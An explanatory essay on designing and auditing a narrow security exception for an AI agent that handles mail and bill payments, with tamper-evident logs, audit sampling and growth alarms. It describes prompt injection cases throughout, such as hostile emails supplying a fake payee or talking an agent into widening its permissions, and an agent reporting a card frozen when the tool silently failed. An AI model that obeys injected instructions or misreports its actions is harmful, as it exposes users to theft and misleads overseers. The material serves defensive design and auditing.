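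The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a technical standard commonly used to connect agents to outside tools, deals with agent consent more directly than these statutes do. *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight* (Ou, 2026) quotes the November 2025 version, which requires "explicit user consent before invoking any tool". Read literally, this rule has no exceptions, so letting an agent read data in the background would be hard to reconcile with it unless connecting an app counts as consent to every later use.

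The standard also states that the protocol can't enforce this rule, and leaves developers to build their own consent steps. Tools can carry labels such as "read-only" or "destructive", but the standard warns against relying on them for security decisions, since an untrusted tool could be mislabelled. When Ou wrote in February 2026, the protocol had no message for requesting approval. Each developer had therefore built its own approval system, so one agent could ask the user before an action that another agent, using the same tool, would let run.

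## Designing and auditing an exception for an AI agent

Agents share no standard for requesting approval, so each developer also writes its own exceptions. Suppose a company sells an agent that reads its users' mail and pays their bills. The agent asks before every payment, but its terms say it "may act without asking where necessary for security". This clause and the narrower one that replaces it below are hypothetical.

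### How the clause would grow

A user who accepts the clause is probably thinking of a stolen card. But the company decides what "security" means and benefits whenever its agent can skip a prompt. At first the agent might block a card after a theft. Within a year it might be paying overdue insurance bills at night, on the reasoning that an uninsured house is a security risk.

The clause could expand without any change to its wording. The company can avoid trying its users' patience by invoking the clause instead of asking for consent, so it has most reason to do so where users often refuse. It could also raise the amounts gradually, since moving €200 out of an account that looks compromised seems a modest step once the agent has moved €50. The clause also has no end date, so it would outlast whatever wave of fraud prompted it.

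The company could also find new uses for what the agent reads. To spot fraud, the agent has to open bank alerts, receipts and travel bookings, and the company could use the same messages to recommend insurance. If the company decided that reading a message isn't "acting", the agent could read anything without needing the exception.

Exceptions for agents carry a further danger that exceptions in data protection statutes don't, because strangers can supply the facts that an agent relies on to apply them. In a common fraud, a caller pretends to be from the victim's bank and tells them to move their savings to a "safe account". An agent could receive the same story by email and might conclude that the transfer was necessary for security.

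### A narrower clause

A clause that resists this growth would name the event, the action and the limits:

> If the user's bank flags a charge on a card, the agent may freeze that card for 24 hours without asking. It may not move money or reuse the data it read. It must tell the user within one hour. It may do this at most twice a month. This permission lapses after 90 days unless the user renews it.

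| Limit | Growth it prevents | Emergency it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Only after the bank flags a charge | The company, or a scammer, deciding what "security" means | A theft that the user notices before the bank does |
| A 24-hour freeze, with no transfers | Small transfers leading to larger ones | A thief emptying a savings account |
| No reuse | Purpose drift | A receipt suggesting that the thief also has the user's passport |
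| Notice within an hour | Broad readings that nobody contests | None, though it may wake the user at 3 a.m. |
| Twice a month | Routine use because the exception is cheaper than asking | A third flagged charge |
| Lapse after 90 days | Renewal by default | A theft on day 91, if the user ignored the renewal request |

The flag has to arrive over the agent's own connection to the bank. An email that looks like an alert doesn't count, however convincing it is.

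A freeze suits an exception because the user can undo it. A mistaken freeze usually causes nothing worse than a declined payment at a petrol station, but it could be serious for someone trying to pay a hospital abroad. The one-hour notice lets the user lift the freeze early.

The narrow clause will sometimes cost people money. Suppose that each year one user in 1,000 loses €800 to a theft that only a transfer could have stopped, an average loss of €0.80 per user. If a mistaken transfer loses €2,000, the broad clause does better only if it causes fewer than one such mistake a year for every 2,500 users, even assuming it stops all of those thefts. Scammers would also target the broad clause once they learned about it, so its error rate would probably rise.

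When an emergency falls outside the list, the agent can still ask. It could call the user instead of sending a notification, or contact a second person the user named in advance. Someone on a long flight with no such contact might still lose money. Adding "or in other urgent cases" would protect that person but bring back the original problem. If users keep running into the same gap, the company can propose a specific addition, such as freezing a card when the user reports a stolen phone, and let each user accept or decline it.

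### Enforcing the limits in software

Separate software has to check each action against these limits before it happens, because a model can misread limits written in its instructions or follow hostile instructions in an email. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes several levels at which such software can apply least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. For the card clause, the software would check that the agent is using the freeze tool, that the bank has flagged a charge on the card being frozen and that the freeze lasts 24 hours. It would also prevent the agent from passing wider powers to a helper agent.

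Developers don't get all of this by default. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an audit of three frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build agents. All three controlled which tools an agent could use, but none checked the values the agent passed to a tool unless the developer added that check. Without it, an agent permitted to freeze cards could freeze the wrong card for a year.

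*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) addresses this weakness. In its example, a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, and a hostile message supplies a different account. The tool and the amount are correct, so checking them would not stop the payment. ToolFence also checks where the recipient's details came from and how many times the agent may pay. With the model Qwen3-max, it cut the rate of successful attacks on a standard test from 21.2% to zero, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 2 percentage points. If an agent needs a permission that the original plan left out, a separate model can grant it. That is convenient for an extra file search, but for payments it would let a model extend the list of exceptions.

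Another system, *Trident* (2026), sends such requests to the user. An administrator writes a fixed outer policy that neither the agent nor the user can override. Within that policy, the system can allow, for example, one payment of up to $5,000 to an account in the company's supplier records. The account number can't come from an email. If the user approves an action that the task's rules don't cover, the approval applies only to that exact action, and only once.

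Trident's designers tested it on 45 tasks in which the agent had to read untrusted messages to know what to do. Without a defence, 68.1% of attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded. Trident cut this to 4.1% with a simulated user who approved every request, and to zero with one who refused every request that showed the attacker's action. If real users refused only 13.6% of such requests, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, about 3.5% of attacks would succeed. The user's approval therefore adds little unless the user is attentive. Most of the protection came from keeping untrusted messages away from the model that plans the agent's actions. In 93.3% of attacked runs across the four models tested, the planner never proposed the attacker's action, so the user had nothing to refuse. The outer policy mattered less. With every request approved, replacing it with generic rules raised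 the success rate on GPT-4.1 from 4.1% to 5.8%.

The same tests included Progent, in which a model revises the agent's permissions as it reads new material. An attacker's email could therefore lead the model to widen those permissions. When the testers approved every revision, between 7.0% and 41.8% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. An agent with the card clause should never rewrite that clause based on emails it reads.

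Trident also limits how much the planning model can learn from an email. A second model reads the email and answers fixed questions, and each yes-or-no answer uses one bit of a budget. With a total budget of b bits, an attacker can choose among at most 2^b courses of action. The median test run used at least 19 bits, which allows more than 500,000 courses, so the limit did little in the tests. It would restrict an attacker much more under the card clause, which needs only one answer, about whether the bank flagged a charge. An attacker who forged that answer could cause a needless freeze but nothing worse.

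The tests are limited. Trident's designers wrote the tasks and policies themselves, and they chose older models because newer ones resist many of these attacks on their own. Trident cost $0.10 to $0.24 per run, compared with at most about $0.05 without a defence. Under attack, it completed 54% to 74% of the tasks, and far fewer when an email determined which actions to take. Freezing a card is much simpler than those tasks, so Trident should interfere with it less.

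The bank can enforce some limits better than the agent's maker can. *Back to the Future*, a post on agent security from NIST, the US standards agency, warns against giving agents long-lived keys with broad access and notes that developers can already issue short-lived, narrowly scoped ones. If the agent's key can only freeze cards and expires after 90 days, the bank will refuse a transfer even if an attacker has taken over the agent. The agent would need a different key to pay bills, and could use it only after the user approved the payment.

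The payment standard AP2 already ties a purchase to the user's approval in a similar way. The user signs a mandate stating what the agent may buy, and the other parties check the final purchase against it. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* reports that the specification recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task. Kaushik of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, calls mandates "a durable record of consent". Mandates could cover the agent's ordinary bills, leaving the exception for freezes only.

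### What each log entry records

Each use of the exception should produce an entry with five parts:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Bank alert 7714, a €640 charge flagged at 02:13 |
| Evidence | The alert itself, with the bank's digital signature |
| Action | Card ending 4471 frozen at 02:14 until 02:14 the next day |
| Data touched | Two emails, by message number, and no attachments |
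| Notice sent | Message to the user's phone at 02:15 |

The evidence has to come from the bank, because a model can write a plausible reason for any freeze. Hospital staff and FBI agents gave ready-made reasons when their systems accepted them, and a model would write such reasons more fluently.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) lists further items that auditors look for, including the agent's identity, the person who authorised it and the result of the permission check. The software should write the entry when the action happens, because an entry written at the end of the week would probably record how the freeze should have gone instead of how it went.

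The permission can change during the 90 days. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes recording authorisation as a state that changes over time. If the user withdrew permission at 02:10, the freeze at 02:14 was a breach, but an auditor can detect it only if the log includes the withdrawal.

The log should also include attempts that the software blocked. One blocked attempt to freeze a card for the third time in a month causes no harm, but a thousand suggest that the cap is too low or that the agent is misreading alerts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends also logging plans that the agent itself rejected and letting users see what it did on their behalf.

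A company could still edit its own log. One defence is a hash, a short code computed from an entry's contents. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format in which hashes link each record to the one before it. If somebody changes entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one that entry 41 depends on. But a company that controls the whole log can recalculate every hash from entry 40 onwards. It could send the latest hash to an outside body every day, so that a rewritten log would no longer match the outside copy.

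Hood (2026) proposes in *AGTP-LOG* that a separate log operator sign the records, so that an agent can't forge its own history. Sahu (2026) writes in *Agent Action Receipts* that a log its operator can quietly edit is "evidence of intent, not evidence of fact". These proposals are drafts submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body to which anyone may submit a draft.

### Matching the log against the bank's records

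Even a log that nobody can alter may be incomplete. Suppose the company's log lists 1,000 freezes in three months, while the bank's records show 1,040 made with the agent's key. An auditor could check all 1,000 entries, find nothing wrong and never learn about the other 40. The FBI's compliance figures had the same weakness, because they left out searches made with a tool whose use nobody was counting. The auditor should therefore choose cases from the bank's list and look for the matching log entries.

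This works only if the bank can tell the agent from its user. NIST staff warn that people often give agents their own passwords. If this user did so, the bank would record the agent's freeze as the user's, and the auditor would have no bank record of a freeze by the agent to match.

Checking each freeze in the log against the bank's records reveals any that the bank never made. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes tests in which agents recovered worst from errors when a tool returned plausible but wrong data without an error message. A freeze tool could fail in the same way. The agent would then tell the user that the card was safe, and the log would record the freeze as made.

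The bank can't check whether the company obeys the ban on reuse, because it doesn't know which emails the agent read or what the company did with them. The mail provider's access records can show which messages the agent opened, but not how the company used them. An auditor could plant a message about an invented purchase, such as a pram, in some test accounts and watch for offers of baby clothes. Seeing no such offers would be weak evidence of compliance, because the company might be using the data in a way that produces no offers. Keeping the software that checks alerts disconnected from the company's marketing systems gives better protection, and an auditor can inspect that separation directly.

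### How many cases to check

An auditor can't read every entry if there are many thousands, but can work out how many randomly chosen ones are enough. Suppose a share p of all freezes is misuse. The chance that one random case is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants that chance to be at most 5%, so that a clean sample would be unlikely if misuse were really that common. Solving for n gives:

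n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For p = 1%, this is −2.9957 ÷ −0.01005, or 298.1, which rounds up to 299.

| Misuse rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 | 5 hours |
| 1% or more | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 250 hours |

The number of cases an auditor needs to sample is roughly three divided by the misuse rate. It hardly depends on the total number of freezes, so the sample is about the same size for 20,000 freezes as for two million.

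The formula assumes that auditors recognise every case of misuse. If they miss one in five, they would see a true rate of 1% as 0.8% and need 373 clean cases instead of 299. They should also decide beforehand what to do if they find a bad case. To rule out a 1% rate with one bad case in the sample, they need 473 cases. An auditor who finds one bad case in 299 and then looks for a reason to discount it has not ruled out a 1% rate.

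Each exception needs its own audit sample. If an audit covers 299 random actions and only ten are card freezes, finding no misuse in those ten rules out only misuse rates of about 26% or more. Without separate samples, a company could add a new exception and hide its misuse among thousands of harmless actions.

A limit of "less than 1%" may also be too high. With 12,000 freezes a year, it allows nearly 120 cases of misuse. That may be acceptable for reversible freezes, but it would not be for transfers.

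### An alarm on the exception share

Sampling shows whether the agent follows the clause, but exceptions can also grow while every use follows the rules. The company could add new exceptions, or more users could switch them on. The exception share detects this kind of growth.

Suppose the share starts at 2% and grows by a tenth of itself each month. After one month it is 2.2%, an increase too small to prompt a review. After 24 months it is 2% × 1.1²⁴, or 19.7%.

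| Month | Exception share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% |
| 6 | 3.5% |
| 12 | 6.3% |
| 18 | 11.1% |
| 24 | 19.7% |

An alarm that compares each month with the one before will miss this. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a month, a 2% share is 200 exceptions, and chance alone typically moves that number by about 14 either way, so the first month's rise of 20 looks ordinary. An alarm that compares each month with the starting share would catch the growth by the third month, when there would be 266 exceptions, a number chance would hardly ever produce. A simple rule that triggers when the share doubles would go off in the eighth month, at 4.3%.

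The starting point has to stay fixed. If the company resets it every January, the share can nearly double every year without triggering the alarm.

A company could also lower the share of exceptions by having the agent ask for approval of more trivial actions. With 10,000 extra requests a month, the same 200 exceptions would be only 1% of the total. The auditor should therefore track both the share and the number of exceptions per user, and compare freezes with the number of charges the bank flags. If freezes and flagged charges rise together, the agent may be responding to more fraud.

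The alarm also needs a consequence. Justice Department lawyers reported on the FBI's searches for years before the software changed and the number of searches fell. When the alarm goes off, the agent could return to asking before every action until someone outside the company has reviewed the exceptions. A company that finds this disruptive would have a reason to keep its exceptions under control.

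### Users who switch the checks off

People who find an agent's limits tiresome may turn them all off. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in the mode that drops almost every check. NIST's staff similarly argue that consumers will keep sharing passwords with agents unless the secure method is also the easy one.

A narrow clause can cause more harm than a broad one if it leads enough users to switch off all checks. Suppose that each year, per 10,000 users, the broad clause causes 10 harmful actions, the narrow clause causes one, and an agent with no checks causes 50. If a share s of users responds to the narrow clause by switching off all checks, the total is (1 − s) × 1 + s × 50, which exceeds 10 once s is above about 18%.

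A company that introduces a narrow clause should therefore measure how many users switch the checks off before and after. It can also make the checks less annoying by asking about unlisted cases instead of refusing them, and by prompting once per task instead of ten times. Trident asked its users for approval about once per attacked task, which most people could probably tolerate. Some limits should remain even when the user turns everything else off. For example, if the bank's key can't make transfers, it still can't after the user switches off the agent's prompts.

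### Gaming the cap

The clause allows two freezes a month. If "month" means a calendar month, an agent could freeze a card on 30 and 31 January and again on 1 and 2 February, which would leave the user without it for four days. A limit of "twice in any 30 days" would prevent this.

A user with three agents could face six freezes if each agent has its own cap. The bank can prevent this by counting freezes per card, whichever agent requests them. Trident's designers describe the same problem with payments that each stay within a limit but together exceed it. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies how permissions held by several agents can add up to more than anyone meant to grant.

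Thieves could also exploit the cap. They might make two small suspicious charges, wait for both freezes to expire, and then make a large one. The agent would have to ask the user before freezing the card again, and a slow reply could let the charge through. A higher cap would help against this attack but would make it easier for the agent to use the exception routinely. It seems better to keep the cap and make the third alert very hard to miss, since two freezes in a month already suggest that the user needs a new card.

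The company could also widen the exception by agreeing with the bank to count more charges as suspicious. The clause would stay the same and every freeze would comply with it, so an auditor would notice only by tracking how many charges per thousand the bank flags.

### Logs as surveillance

A detailed log creates a privacy problem. If 50,000 users each receive 40 emails a day and the agent opens and logs every one, the company collects two million records a day of who wrote to whom and when. Most of the people in those records never agreed to deal with the agent. The Court of Justice restricted the storage of the same kind of information about phone calls.

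The company can keep much less than that and still allow an audit. For a freeze, the log needs the message numbers, not the senders or the text, and the messages can stay in the user's mailbox. An auditor who selects that case can ask the user for permission to read them. Replacing a card number with its hash adds little protection on its own, because somebody can hash every possible number and look for a match. The company should therefore include a secret key in the hash.

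How long the company should keep the log depends on what it might need to prove. A draft European standard, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, would require logs of systems that could cause irreversible harm to be kept until somebody can identify the harm and its cause. The company could delete entries about card freezes much sooner, perhaps a few months after the clause lapses. The ban on reuse should also cover the log, since using it to learn when customers are awake, for example, would be purpose drift.

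### Who should audit

The company that makes the agent has the best access to the records and is the only one that can fix the software, but its product looks better when an audit finds nothing. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* cites US government security controls that address this conflict by separating duties and by protecting audit records from people who might change or delete them. The company could monitor its system every day, as long as somebody else chose the cases to audit and judged them.

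Users can check their own entries. With two freezes a month, each user has at most six before the clause expires. These would take a few minutes to read, though many users won't read them. Those who do will notice a freeze with no reason behind it, but they can't see that the company treats thousands of other people the same way.

The bank has the records that make matching possible, but it isn't neutral either. Freezes reduce its fraud losses, so it has little reason to complain about too many of them. An independent auditor should pick cases at random from the bank's list of freezes and compare them with the company's log. If the company pays for the audit, it should not be able to choose the cases, see them in advance or stop the auditor from publishing the result.

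Few rules require any of this yet. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs only from high-risk systems (VDE, *EU AI Act*, 2025), which usually don't include agents that pay household bills. The European logging standard is still a draft, with publication planned for 2027. The Model Context Protocol has no built-in logging standard, according to Duraphe's *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* (2026).

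In the United States, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sought public comment on how to give an agent least privilege when its actions are hard to predict, and how to link each action to the person who authorised it. NIST's cybersecurity centre has since released a summary of the replies and plans to publish more in stages.

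Banks could act before the standards are ready, because an agent can't freeze a card without a key from the bank. A bank could refuse to issue keys to agents whose makers don't keep such a log or don't let an outsider compare it with the bank's records.
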